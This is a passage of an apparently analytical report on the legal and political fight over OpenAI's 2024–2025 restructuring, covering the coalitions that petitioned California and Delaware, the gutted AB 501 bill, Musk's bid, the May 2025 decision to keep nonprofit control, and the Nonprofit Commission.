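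On April 3, ten days after filing that text, Papan replaced all of it with provisions on aircraft liens. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025) reported that she didn't announce the change, and the protest group Stop AI seems to have spotted it first. Supporters who had been collecting signatures for an open letter in favour of the bill added a postscript expressing their shock, according to *New Bill AB 501 to Prevent OpenAI’s Non-profit Conversion*.

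Papan's office told KQED that the policy was complex and needed more time and resources. Marcus, in *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit*, repeated a rumour that Altman had called Papan just before the change. Nobody has produced evidence of such a call. Private pressure is possible, since OpenAI did employ lobbyists in Sacramento. But the official explanation is also believable, because checking how such a broad ban would affect other nonprofits needed more than a few weeks.

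The bill never returned to its original subject. The governor signed it on September 27, 2026, as a law on lawsuits and liens, according to GovBuddy's *AB 501* (2026).

### What each group wanted

| Group | Members by April 2025 | Known funding | Addressee | Demand | Main worry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public Citizen | One national consumer group | No funder specific to this campaign known | California's attorney general | Dissolve the nonprofit, endow new charities, keep AGI out of purely private hands | Charitable money and control of AGI |
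| EyesOnOpenAI | More than 50 California foundations, civic groups and unions | No separate budget known; several members are large foundations | California's attorney general | Value the assets and transfer that value to independent charities | Charitable money and the precedent for nonprofits |
| Not For Private Gain | Ten former employees, plus academics and advocacy groups | Encode receives money from the Omidyar Network | Both attorneys general | Keep the nonprofit in control and strengthen its board | Safety |
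| CANI | Researchers, nonprofits and consumer advocates | Lessig and the Balaji family, among others | California's legislature | Ban conversions of large startup nonprofits | Holding AI charities to their mission |

The groups overlapped more than the table shows. The Omidyar Network funded Encode and also signed EyesOnOpenAI's letters. Lessig helped fund CANI, represented the former employees in court and signed the Not For Private Gain letter.

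The coalitions' members disagreed about AI itself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has warned for years that advanced AI could escape human control. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, has long dismissed such fears. Marcus noted that both signed the petition for AB 501. They could do so because the bill addressed only whether a charity may turn itself into a business.

The appeals to the attorneys general worked the same way. Someone who thinks AGI is mostly hype can object to a charity giving up assets for too little money, and someone who fears extinction can object to the charity losing control. Both will want an official to stop the deal and question the directors.

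### Where the demands conflicted

The groups agreed on stopping OpenAI's plan but not on what should replace it. Blackwell told KQED that his coalition was "not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit". It wanted a proper accounting of the assets and an independent charity. A fully paid conversion, modeled on Blue Cross, would have met those demands, but it would have been a defeat for Not For Private Gain because it would have ended the nonprofit's control. AB 501, as first drafted, would have made such a deal illegal.

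Both camps also asked for independence, but EyesOnOpenAI wanted a charity separate from the company, while Not For Private Gain wanted directors free of investors' influence who still ran the company through the nonprofit.

A former employee told Obsolete that the debate about fair market value was a distraction. The former employee compared OpenAI's nonprofit to a hypothetical charity for safe nuclear technology that controlled the Manhattan Project in 1943, and asked what price could justify selling. Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who signed the Not For Private Gain letter, could not think of a price that would justify it.

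The newsletter's reporter suggested that an independent charity with $150 billion might do more good by lobbying for binding safeguards on advanced AI in every country. This is a serious argument, since OpenAI is only one company and rivals could overtake it if it slowed down. But neither of EyesOnOpenAI's demands would have required the new charities to spend anything on AI safety.

Much of this disagreement was about whether the nonprofit still had real control. Weissman thought it did not. In March 2024 he had written that he could hardly imagine any future board restoring the nonprofit's purpose, because its members would remember what happened to their predecessors. If he was right, the nonprofit would be getting billions of dollars for control that was already worthless.

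Not For Private Gain's plan depended on repairing the board, and the old board's failure to withstand pressure from employees and investors in November 2023 is strong evidence against it. But that board faced them alone, and one with its own staff, backed by an attorney general, might hold out longer. Selling control is also very hard to reverse, which is a good reason to try repairing the board first.

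The former employee quoted by Obsolete suspected OpenAI of trying to win over California's charities with the promise of a large new funder. Money could also have motivated EyesOnOpenAI, since its demand would have sent a huge sum to nonprofits, possibly including some of its own members or their grantees. But several of its leading members are already rich foundations that would gain little from another foundation, so their interest in the precedent seems a better explanation of why they joined.

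### Musk and Meta as unwelcome allies

Two of OpenAI's competitors were also fighting the restructuring. Meta wrote to Bonta on December 12, 2024, urging him to stop it and warning of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley" if startups could enjoy a nonprofit's tax advantages until they began to make money (The Markup, 2025). Aguilar gave a very similar warning seven weeks later. Meta's support showed that the argument appealed beyond the charity world, but it also let OpenAI portray its critics as helping a rival.

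Musk gave the coalitions more to use, starting with the material in his lawsuit. EyesOnOpenAI's January letter called the suit's arguments persuasive but attributed them to "other technology companies" and named Musk only in the footnotes.

In February 2025 Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. Altman had reportedly suggested paying about half that (Fortune, 2025). Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, said in *Elon Musk Leads $97.4 Billion Bid to Control OpenAI* (2025) that the board had a duty to sell at fair market value. If it accepted less from OpenAI's own for-profit, it might have to explain itself to state regulators. The board could still refuse to sell to Musk, since its duty was to the mission. But whether or not Musk expected OpenAI to accept, his bid supported EyesOnOpenAI's demand for a valuation with a figure that regulators could hardly ignore.

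Musk's involvement was also a liability, because his company xAI competed with OpenAI and he had become deeply unpopular among Democrats, the party of both attorneys general. He and his associate Shivon Zilis had asked Bonta for relator status, which would have let them sue in California's name. Bonta's office refused on April 14, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* and Obsolete both reported that the office noted Musk's apparent personal and financial interests and did not see how his action served the public. The refusal suited the coalitions well enough, because they wanted Bonta to act himself.

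The letter Not For Private Gain went out three days later and asked for action separate from Musk's suit. Hinton wrote that he was happy to see an effort "that does not involve Elon Musk".

The groups could not separate themselves from Musk completely. Encode had supported his side in the lawsuit, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later cited this as a reason to question who was behind Encode. OpenAI had already asked CANI about possible ties to Musk. CANI denied taking his money, and Politico found no definite sign of a link beyond OpenAI's own suggestions. But CANI was so new that it had not yet had to disclose its funding in tax documents, so outsiders could not easily check the denial.

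## The legal case put to the attorneys general, and OpenAI's change of plan in May 2025

The coalitions opposed a plan that OpenAI (2024) announced in a short blog post on December 27. OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its stated public benefit. The PBC would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the business for PBC shares, at a value that independent financial advisers would set. The nonprofit would also hire its own staff and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

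OpenAI's main reason was that it needed more capital. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, but now it pointed to the hundreds of billions that major companies were investing. It wrote that investors would supply that much capital only in return for conventional shares. It also complained that its structure didn't let the board directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission. It expected the charity to benefit too, because the shares would make the charity one of the best-funded nonprofits in history.

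OpenAI's investors had attached deadlines for restructuring to their funding. According to press reports that EyesOnOpenAI cited, the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in October 2024 would turn into debt if the company did not become a for-profit business within two years. To collect all of the $40 billion round that SoftBank led in March 2025, OpenAI had to finish the restructuring by the end of that year, Fortune reported. SoftBank could take back $10 billion of its $30 billion if the restructuring failed, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Admitted its Nonprofit Board is About to Have a Lot Less Power*.

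Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" within a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported that OpenAI had not explained who would hold the votes in the new company. Brundage also feared that a well-funded separate charity would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company". He thought the mission had to shape product decisions, such as pricing and safety measures.

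### The EyesOnOpenAI petition

On April 9, 2025, the San Francisco Foundation and its allies petitioned Attorney General Bonta, who was already investigating, to go further and sue.

They based their argument on the rule that a charity's property stays charitable, citing *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles*, a 1953 California Supreme Court decision. They counted OpenAI's staff, donations and early research, including the language model GPT-2, among the charitable assets.

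In 2019 OpenAI moved most of this into its for-profit subsidiary. The petitioners conceded that the move was "technically acceptable", but only because the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. On this reasoning, the transfer would become unlawful if the board lost control. They relied on *St. David's Health Care System* and *Redlands Surgical Services*, two federal tax cases about whether a charity in business with a for-profit partner keeps enough control to stay tax-exempt. The petitioners argued that the board had lost control in practice in November 2023, when it failed to remove Altman, and that the December plan would end its legal control as well.

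The part of the argument about November 2023 is weak. A board can lose a dispute with its employees without breaking the law, and directors could reasonably have thought that a company with no staff would do nothing for the mission. The petitioners' best answer was *est of Hawaii*, a 1979 case in which the Tax Court looked past the formal arrangements and found that a nonprofit mainly served the for-profit companies associated with it.

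The petitioners also objected to a change in OpenAI's stated purpose. The 2015 certificate promised that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". OpenAI dropped the promise in 2020, soon after its partnership with Microsoft began, and the petitioners argued that OpenAI could not use donations made under the old purpose for the new one. But "when applicable" had always allowed exceptions, and the petitioners accepted that there are good arguments against making advanced AI freely available.

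The petitioners' tax argument was about who would get the profits, because federal law bars a charity from letting its earnings benefit private people. Using press and analyst reports, they calculated that Microsoft would receive 75 percent of profits until it recovered its $13 billion, and then 49 percent until it reached a cap of about $92 billion. The nonprofit would get 2 percent in that second period, or $200 million if annual profit were $10 billion. But tax exemption is a matter for the Internal Revenue Service, as Bonta's office had noted when it turned down Musk's request to sue in California's name.

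The 2 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the petitioners' demand that any valuation be at least $97.4 billion, the amount of Musk's bid. Two percent of a $300 billion company is $6 billion, so the rest would have to come from the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps and its control of the company. But the petitioners thought the caps so high that they might be "entirely theoretical". If so, the right to profits above them is worth little, and almost the whole price is for control.

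OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law would normally govern its internal affairs, such as its bylaws and meetings. The petitioners therefore had to explain why California could act. They cited *Lidow v. Superior Court*, a 2012 California decision that makes an exception where another state has a stronger connection to the dispute, and argued that OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California.

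The petitioners asked Bonta to investigate, using forensic accounting, and to sue to halt the restructuring until he had resolved every concern about assets, control and purpose. They needed his power to demand documents because they could not find out what share of the company the nonprofit owned or how later deals had diluted it.

Finally, they wanted all the charitable assets to go to independent charities. Under the petition, which was stricter on this point than the coalition's public summary, the recipients would need the skills and track record to advance OpenAI's own purpose.

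This transfer is the weakest step in the petition. The petitioners treated control as an asset with a price, but did not explain whether the new charities would receive that control or money instead. If the charities received money, they would have to show how it could do as much for safe AGI as controlling OpenAI. If they received control, they would be supervising a frontier AI company, and it is hard to name an existing charity that has done anything similar.

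### Why Not For Private Gain thought no price was high enough

*Not for Private Gain* argued that the states should ask whether giving up control would advance OpenAI's purpose, and that fair market value was irrelevant. It reasoned that California cases such as *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964) hold a charity to its purpose, and that building AGI and raising money were only means to OpenAI's purpose. It argued that giving up control could not advance that purpose, because a charity with tens of billions of dollars could try to buy influence over how companies develop AGI but could no longer buy as much as the nonprofit already had.

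The legal argument put to the attorneys general cited a dispute over Hershey Foods as precedent. In 2002 the charitable trust that controlled the company wanted to sell its stake, and Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop it. The court thought that even a premium for control would not make up for losing that control, since few trusts control one of the country's largest and best-known companies. The comparison is apt, although a Pennsylvania ruling does not bind California or Delaware.

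The signatories' main Delaware authority was *Oberly v. Kirby*. Under that decision, directors have a special duty, and any action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals is beyond the corporation's powers, even if directors with no personal stake approve it.

They also pointed out that OpenAI was not offering to pay for control. It planned to exchange the nonprofit's existing economic interest for shares of equal value, so the nonprofit might get nothing for giving up control. The nonprofit also did not need to give up control to do charity, since it could already make grants and had made more than $10 million of them in its 2020 fiscal year.

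OpenAI's stated reasons did not impress them:

- OpenAI argued in court that its structure made it harder to attract investment and staff. The signatories replied that competitive success helps the mission only if humanity is better off when OpenAI wins. They doubted this, citing reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests and had never given its safety team the 20 percent of computing power it promised.
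- OpenAI had warned the US government about China's AI ambitions. The signatories suggested that it could help another American developer, or the government itself, instead of competing with them.
- Investors found the profit caps unfamiliar and wanted simpler shares. The signatories saw no reason why simpler shares required an end to nonprofit control.

The last of these points mattered most in practice, because it showed how OpenAI could give investors what they wanted and still keep the nonprofit in charge. The signatories did not want that trade because they also wanted to keep the caps.

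They also had a 2019 comment by Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president. Asked why OpenAI had not become a PBC, he answered that it needed to "custom-write rules" including a duty to the charter, capped returns and full nonprofit control.

The signatories were right that money is a poor substitute for control, but it is harder to show that selling control is unlawful. Their legal argument depended on control being useful, and it is useful only while OpenAI stays near the frontier. If OpenAI's structure kept it from raising capital, the nonprofit would fully control a company that no longer mattered much. OpenAI wrote in its charter that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Still, it had not proved that it had to choose between nonprofit control and raising enough capital. It had just raised $40 billion with the nonprofit in charge, although investors had made part of the money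 conditional on restructuring.

### The former employees' brief

The twelve former employees who had asked on April 11 to support Musk's case made a similar argument to a federal court. They had worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024. They wrote that if the nonprofit agreed to give up its controlling role, that "would fundamentally violate its mission", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025).

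They could give evidence that outside lawyers could not about why people had joined. They described nonprofit control as critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and keep talent, while OpenAI was arguing that its structure made recruitment harder. Both may be true of different years, since a researcher choosing an idealistic laboratory in 2018 faced a very different job market from one weighing Meta's offers in 2025.

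The judge refused to accept the brief because she found that it consisted of factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues she had to decide at that stage. The brief therefore helped the public campaign more than it helped Musk's case.

### The announcement of May 5 and what it left open

On May 5, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Most of the December plan did not change. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC, and the nonprofit would still receive shares, in an amount that independent financial advisers would support.

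The new plan would remove the profit caps. Altman said they had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not now that there were many strong AI companies. This is a strange argument for removing them. If competition will keep any one company's profits below the caps, then the caps cost investors almost nothing, and the main reason to drop them is that investors find them confusing.

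OpenAI did not explain what it meant by control. Fred Blackwell of the San Francisco Foundation objected that the plan did not address the nonprofit's "independence from profit-seeking", according to the foundation's *News Round-Up*. EyesOnOpenAI renewed its call for an investigation.

Five of the people behind *Not for Private Gain* replied on May 12 with an update to it. They called the change a possible "step in the right direction". OpenAI had published so few details that they had to work from Delaware's default rules. They also could not see the subsidiary's operating agreement, which set out the nonprofit's existing powers. They compared both plans with six safeguards from their April letter.

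| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan | May 5 plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit comes second to the mission | Yes | No | No by default |
| Leaders owe the mission a duty that attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Yes | Reportedly no | No |
| Most directors are independent | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
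| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing and assist a safety-minded project that is close to AGI | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

The update focused on the duty to the mission, which a PBC's directors would only have to balance against profit. The nonprofit could not change that by choosing the directors. If it fired directors for releasing a profitable model it thought unsafe, their replacements would have the same duty to balance and might feel bound to make the same decision.

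This worry seems overstated. Delaware law gives PBC directors broad discretion, so if the nonprofit appoints people who care about safety, they can lawfully put it first almost every time. The real problem is that nothing requires them to. If the nonprofit's board picks directors who prefer profit, or is too weak to replace them, the law gives the public little help. According to the update, nobody had won, or apparently even brought, a reported case to enforce a PBC's public benefit in more than a decade.

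The nonprofit would also lose day-to-day power. It ran the existing subsidiary through a wholly owned management company. A controlling shareholder normally only elects and removes directors and votes on major transactions. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had not yet decided whether the nonprofit could remove directors.

The attorneys general would lose power along with the nonprofit, because they supervise it and can act on the company only through its powers. Tong (2025), in *Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan*, reported this as one of the group's chief concerns. They could still press the nonprofit to replace the directors of a public benefit corporation, but that is a slow way to stop a dangerous release.

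The update proposed that OpenAI write into the PBC's certificate of incorporation that directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission and the charter. OpenAI should then either give the nonprofit at least the powers it had over the subsidiary, including the power to fire executives, or create another enforcement system as independent and strong as the attorneys general. Delaware law allows a certificate to contain provisions of this kind. The request was moderate, since a company could accept all of it and still issue ordinary shares. The update left the caps and the ownership of AGI for later.

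### OpenAI's defence

On May 15, OpenAI's lawyers answered the April petition in a 13-page letter to Bonta. They cleared up one of the questions from May 12. The nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. The company could not be sold or change its mission without the nonprofit's consent.

Most of the defence relied on the new plan. The lawyers argued that because the nonprofit would keep control, there was no conversion, and the health-care cases of the 1990s did not apply. They also argued that Musk's bid was irrelevant because there was no sale of control to value, and that Bonta could not halt a restructuring OpenAI no longer intended to carry out.

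This was effective but hardly fair to the petitioners. OpenAI faulted them for saying it planned to end nonprofit control, but Obsolete pointed out that this had been OpenAI's plan when they wrote.

The lawyers responded to the alleged misuse of assets by arguing that the nonprofit's assets were now mainly its financial stakes in the subsidiary, which OpenAI had never diverted. They said it had exchanged the earlier assets for a stake of equal value in 2019. They also argued that the cases the petitioners cited were different. One involved telemarketers who raised charitable donations under false pretences, and in another a nonprofit had allegedly given its property to its own members for nothing. OpenAI's conduct looks very different from either, but the lawyers' argument depends on the 2019 valuation, and their letter gave no figures from it.

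On tax, they compared OpenAI to Mozilla, whose charitable foundation controls the company that makes the Firefox browser. The comparison supports the claim that a charity may own a business. It offers little support for OpenAI's arrangement, because the Mozilla Foundation owns its company outright, so there are no outside investors whose interests could conflict with the mission.

The lawyers also told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest because of OpenAI's structure. Obsolete contrasted this with an earlier Bloomberg report that investors had wanted to buy more of the October 2024 round than OpenAI was selling. Both accounts can be true, but OpenAI was not in an emergency if it had more willing investors than it needed.

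The letter's account of control is its weakest part. The lawyers wrote that the PBC would operate under the nonprofit's control "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today", but acknowledged in the same passage that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, which the existing structure did not require. Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain welcomed the power to hire and fire directors but called it "a far cry from the direct control" that the nonprofit already had.

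### What caused the change

OpenAI said it changed its plan after hearing from "civic leaders" and holding discussions with both attorneys general. OpenAI took part in those discussions, so its account is useful evidence, but it also had reasons to explain the decision this way. It still needed the attorneys general to accept the plan, and it would not have wanted to credit Musk. It did not name the civic leaders, who might have been its critics, its own newly appointed advisers, or both.

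The attorneys general had the strongest means of forcing OpenAI to change its plan. Fortune reported that OpenAI needed Bonta's approval. California's notice rule for charities doesn't require approval, but either state could sue. Even if the state lost, a lawsuit that delayed the plan by a year could have cost OpenAI $10 billion, because SoftBank's deadline was the end of 2025. Both offices had been involved for months. Bonta's deputy had written to OpenAI in December 2024, and Delaware's attorney general filed a brief in Musk's case on December 30, three days after OpenAI published its plan.

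It is harder to say how much the coalitions added. OpenAI changed course 26 days after the petition and 18 days after the Not For Private Gain letter, which is quick for a decision of this size. The directors may well have been moving that way already, since the *Financial Times* had reported in February, well before either document, that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit. But Public Citizen and EyesOnOpenAI had been writing to Bonta since before that report, and the petitioners credited themselves and others for his investigation. Most likely, the coalitions made it more embarrassing for two elected attorneys general to let the original plan through, and gave the officials' lawyers arguments for resisting it.

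Musk probably mattered too, though more through his bid than his lawsuit. The judge had declined in March to halt the restructuring while his case continued, so the lawsuit posed no immediate obstacle. But the February newspaper report on special voting rights came a week after his bid and described such rights as a possible defence against a takeover. The bid also made it expensive to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI did not have to pay for that control if the nonprofit kept it, and its lawyers made almost exactly this argument ten days later against the valuation that EyesOnOpenAI wanted.

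Investors had pushed for the restructuring, so they are unlikely to have asked for the nonprofit to stay in charge, but they accepted it. SoftBank confirmed that it would still invest up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025), and its finance chief told analysts that "nothing has really changed". PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* quoted Altman as saying that the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us".

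Investors had good reason to be calm, because they were getting ordinary shares with no profit caps from a company whose directors would have to consider their interests. The attorneys general, with help from the coalitions, probably forced OpenAI to make a concession, and OpenAI chose one that its investors could easily accept.

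## Consultation without disclosure, March to September 2025

OpenAI credited "civic leaders", among others, with changing its mind in May 2025. It asked such people for advice from March to July, mostly about how its charity should spend money. The coalitions wanted to know how much money the charity would have, how independent of the company it would be, and what it would give up in exchange.

### The March meeting and the partnership emails

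In March 2025, OpenAI sought views on its charitable work at a meeting at the San Francisco Foundation, which had helped organise the January letter asking Attorney General Bonta to block the restructuring. OpenAI did not answer questions about how it would fund the charity or how independent the charity would be.

Advice about charitable work is of little use without those answers. OpenAI's nonprofit reported $23 million in assets for 2023, according to Newsday, enough for a modest programme of local grants. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites press reports from January 2025 that put the nonprofit's proposed stake in the new company at about $30 billion, which would make it one of the largest foundations in the country. A plan that suits a charity with $23 million would make no sense for one with $30 billion. The charity's independence also matters,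 because directors who also run the company may be slow to fund research that finds faults in its models.

OpenAI may not have had the answers in March. It was still working out how large Microsoft's share should be, and its board had not settled the question of control. But in that case it asked for advice too early. The meeting did not win over the foundation, and on April 9 the foundation and its allies petitioned Bonta to sue.

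OpenAI tried again in May, this time by emailing individual members of the coalition. Obsolete quoted a message in which OpenAI's representatives proposed "a different kind of partnership, one built on trust, transparency, and shared goals". They offered no figures or documents in the quoted passage.

In a letter of May 15, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the coalition's petition was full of misconceptions. They accused the company's most powerful detractors, including Musk, of having "sponsored a false narrative" for commercial gain, and wrote that the petition's legal positions echoed those of OpenAI's competitors. Orson Aguilar, the coalition's co-chair, forwarded the letter and the email to Obsolete. He complained that OpenAI was writing directly to his members while "implying that we are working with Musk".

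OpenAI never explicitly made that accusation. Its lawyers did not claim that Musk had paid or directed the petitioners, and they opened the letter by saying they valued the work of civic leaders. But their reply to a group of California nonprofits named Musk nearly twenty times, so Aguilar's reading is natural.

Approaching members one at a time is an ordinary way for a company to build relationships, but it is also an effective way to weaken a coalition, because a union, a large foundation and a small community group may want very different things from a rich new charity.

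The outreach also had a legal use. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the company had created a commission of respected leaders, described their careers at some length, and added that the commission had contacted every petitioner for input. Taking part therefore helped OpenAI show its regulator that it listened, but groups that refused risked looking unreasonable.

### The Nonprofit Commission

OpenAI named the commission's five members on April 15, six days after the petition. Dolores Huerta had co-founded the United Farm Workers union with Cesar Chavez. Monica Lozano had edited the Spanish-language newspaper *La Opinión*, led an education foundation and joined Apple's board. Jack Oliver had co-chaired the ONE Campaign, which fights poverty and disease. Robert Ross had been chief executive of the California Endowment. Daniel Zingale, the commission's convener, had been a senior vice president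 at that foundation and had advised three governors.

OpenAI's five advisers were a shrewd choice for a dispute in California. Two had held senior posts at the Endowment, which had publicly opposed the company's plan by signing EyesOnOpenAI's January letter. None of the five had made a career in AI.

OpenAI asked the advisers to its nonprofit commission how its philanthropy could "address long-term systemic issues" and gave them 90 days. Their work would focus on California. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem* objected that the consultation missed the main dispute, which was over who would control OpenAI's most advanced systems, not how much charitable work it did.

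The commissioners worked quickly. In the report they sent to the board on July 16, they said they had heard from more than 500 individuals and 100 organisations (Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit, 2025). They had sent out formal requests for input, held seven community listening sessions and talked privately with others. They wrote that the organisations represented over seven million Americans, but this is little evidence of what those people think, since nobody had asked most of them.

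Critics of OpenAI took part. The list of participants includes the San Francisco Foundation, LatinoProsperity and the Omidyar Network from EyesOnOpenAI, and Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology from Not For Private Gain. It also includes several groups that work on the dangers of advanced AI, such as the Alignment Research Center.

A group could take part without its main demand appearing under its name. The commissioners quoted the San Francisco Foundation once, on using AI "to identify areas of need", but not on its campaign over the charitable assets.

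Most of the recommendations were about spending:

- An emergency fund would support community groups that had lost other donors.
- Regional hubs of local institutions would help decide what to fund.
- Schools, libraries and congregations would teach people how AI works.
- The nonprofit might test an "AI dividend" in a rural or tribal area where automation had displaced workers.
- Grantmaking staff would serve limited terms, and a human would always lead the organisation. Zingale told the Associated Press, whose article Newsday carried, that he meant the last point seriously.

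They also wanted the nonprofit to pay for independent safety research, and for outsiders to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. After a year, an independent author would publish a report card on how OpenAI and its competitors had done.

The commissioners' report, about 35 pages long, devotes one page to governance. They asked for strong rules on conflicts of interest, regular public reporting, protection from interference by the for-profit business, and enough guaranteed funding to run the nonprofit's programmes in perpetuity. They called OpenAI's accountability to the attorneys general of California and Delaware a strength and wanted it to continue. Elsewhere in the report, they recommended a "fair valuation" of the nonprofit's assets, which was close to what EyesOnOpenAI had been demanding since January.

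These requests are sensible, but several are too general to settle anything. The commissioners wanted the nonprofit's directors to show the "highest loyalty" to its mission, which the law already required of them as directors of a charity. It was harder to say what would happen when the same people also sat on the board of a PBC and had to weigh the mission against shareholders' interests. The commissioners did not discuss the PBC directors' duties, the profit caps or how large the nonprofit's stake should be.

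OpenAI's board responded in three short paragraphs. It thanked the commissioners, called the contributions "valuable input" and promised to keep listening, but did not commit to any recommendation. Few boards would accept such a long report immediately, and by September OpenAI had announced a $50 million grant fund for nonprofits, which was at least in the spirit of the commission's call for quick funding. The report's page on governance produced no similarly quick result.

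### What OpenAI showed the commissioners

The commissioners wrote that OpenAI had given them "unfettered access" to its most senior AI researchers, and they praised the researchers' humility. The commissioners started every conversation themselves. Zingale said they had also decided early on to have no contact with Altman, to protect their independence.

The commissioners had access to people, but those people were badly placed to answer the coalitions' questions. A researcher can explain how OpenAI trains a model or why it worries about a particular risk, but few would know what returns OpenAI had promised each investor or which decisions its largest backers could block. Altman was one of the few people who did know, but the commissioners avoided him, which may have protected them from lobbying.

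The commissioners' report gives no sign that they saw the investors' contracts, the valuation of the nonprofit's interests or the draft terms of the PBC. They might have seen these documents in confidence, but then it would be surprising that they called for a fair valuation without saying whether OpenAI's plan provided one.

Participants at the listening sessions worried that "consultation too often arrives after decisions are made", and some were sceptical of the commission itself. Zingale told the Associated Press that many people felt they were in the dark and wanted to know "where are the important choices being made and who's making them?"

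### The open letter of August 4

Not For Private Gain and EyesOnOpenAI wanted different things for the nonprofit, but both needed the same information to make their case. In August they asked for it in an open letter they organised with The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies.

According to Encode (2025), more than 100 people and organisations signed, including over 50 professors and nine former OpenAI team members. Geoffrey Hinton and Oliver Hart signed again. So did Helen Toner, who was on the board that dismissed Altman, and the actor Stephen Fry. EyesOnOpenAI, which by then had more than 60 members, joined as a coalition. The Midas Project later counted more than 10,000 signatures.

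The signatories called themselves the "legal beneficiaries" of OpenAI's mission, since OpenAI had promised to benefit all of humanity. Al-Sibai's *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind* quotes their complaint that OpenAI was "on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom". The phrase fairly describes the conflict, because the nonprofit was giving up rights to a company it controlled. Its directors had to approve the bargain for the charity while also being responsible for the business that would gain from it.

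They asked OpenAI seven questions:

1. Would it still have a legal duty to put its charitable mission ahead of profit?
2. Would the nonprofit keep its power over the company?
3. Did any of the nonprofit's directors stand to gain financially?
4. Would the profit caps stay, with profits above them going to humanity's benefit?
5. Did OpenAI intend to commercialise AGI?
6. Would it stand by its charter, including the promise to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI?
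7. Would it publish the operating agreement between the nonprofit and its for-profit subsidiary, along with any estimates of profits above the caps?

Some of these questions already had answers. In May OpenAI had said it would drop the profit caps, and its lawyers had conceded that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against other interests. The signatories presumably wanted OpenAI to repeat these answers in public, where they would be embarrassing. Only OpenAI and its investors had the information needed to answer the third and seventh questions.

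The seventh question was the most useful. The operating agreement would have shown what powers the nonprofit held, and the estimates would have shown how much OpenAI itself thought the nonprofit might be giving up. Either could have changed the signatories' minds as well as other people's. For example, if the estimates showed that OpenAI had never expected profits to reach the caps, the nonprofit was losing much less than OpenAI's critics feared.

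OpenAI had not replied publicly to the August letter when a forum post titled *OpenAI sparks trust crisis* summarised it. The company had no obligation to reply, because the letter went to the company rather than a regulator and its signatories had no standing to sue. The letter repeated one of the coalitions' oldest complaints to the party with the least reason to act on it. *Not for Private Gain* had already complained in April that OpenAI had not publicly explained how its plan served its mission.

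### What the public could know

By the end of September 2025, outsiders trying to judge the restructuring could find partial information on each main point, mostly in old statements, leaks and press reports.

| What an outsider needed | What was public | What was not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit caps | A limit of 100 times the investment for the first round; lower limits for later investors; OpenAI's decision to drop the caps | Each later investor's cap, whether the caps were rising, and forecasts of profits above them |
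| The nonprofit's stake | A press report from 2023 of about 2 percent; OpenAI's statement in September that the new stake would exceed $100 billion | The exact share and the valuation behind it |
| Control rights | Power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors, and to block a sale or a change of mission | The existing operating agreement and the full terms of the new company |
| Investor terms | Press reports of deadlines and of SoftBank's right to invest less | The contracts, and the changes OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft |

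The public learned of the control rights in the table because Aguilar sent the lawyers' letter of May 15 to a journalist. Not For Private Gain (2025) had asked for one of those rights, the power to fire directors, without knowing whether OpenAI already planned to grant it.

Other documents about control stayed secret for much longer. One from September 2024 apparently sets out the powers of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which reviews OpenAI's safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to release it.

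### How the size of the cap changes the verdict

The caps were the hardest of these terms for outsiders to judge. OpenAI negotiated them separately with investors after the first round. Altman said in 2021 that they were in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a post that collects the public evidence. The post also cites reports by The Information and The Economist that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged.

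A 20 percent annual rise in the profit caps could determine whether the nonprofit's claim to profits above them was worth hundreds of billions of dollars or nothing.

This example uses invented figures. Investors have put $20 billion into a company, and each can receive up to five times their investment. In 2035 the company pays out $500 billion in profit. Under the old structure, investors take everything up to the cap and the nonprofit takes the rest. Under a proposed new structure, there is no cap and the nonprofit owns 20 percent of the shares. The example ignores employees' stakes, any other shares the nonprofit holds, and the fact that money in 2035 is worth less than money now.

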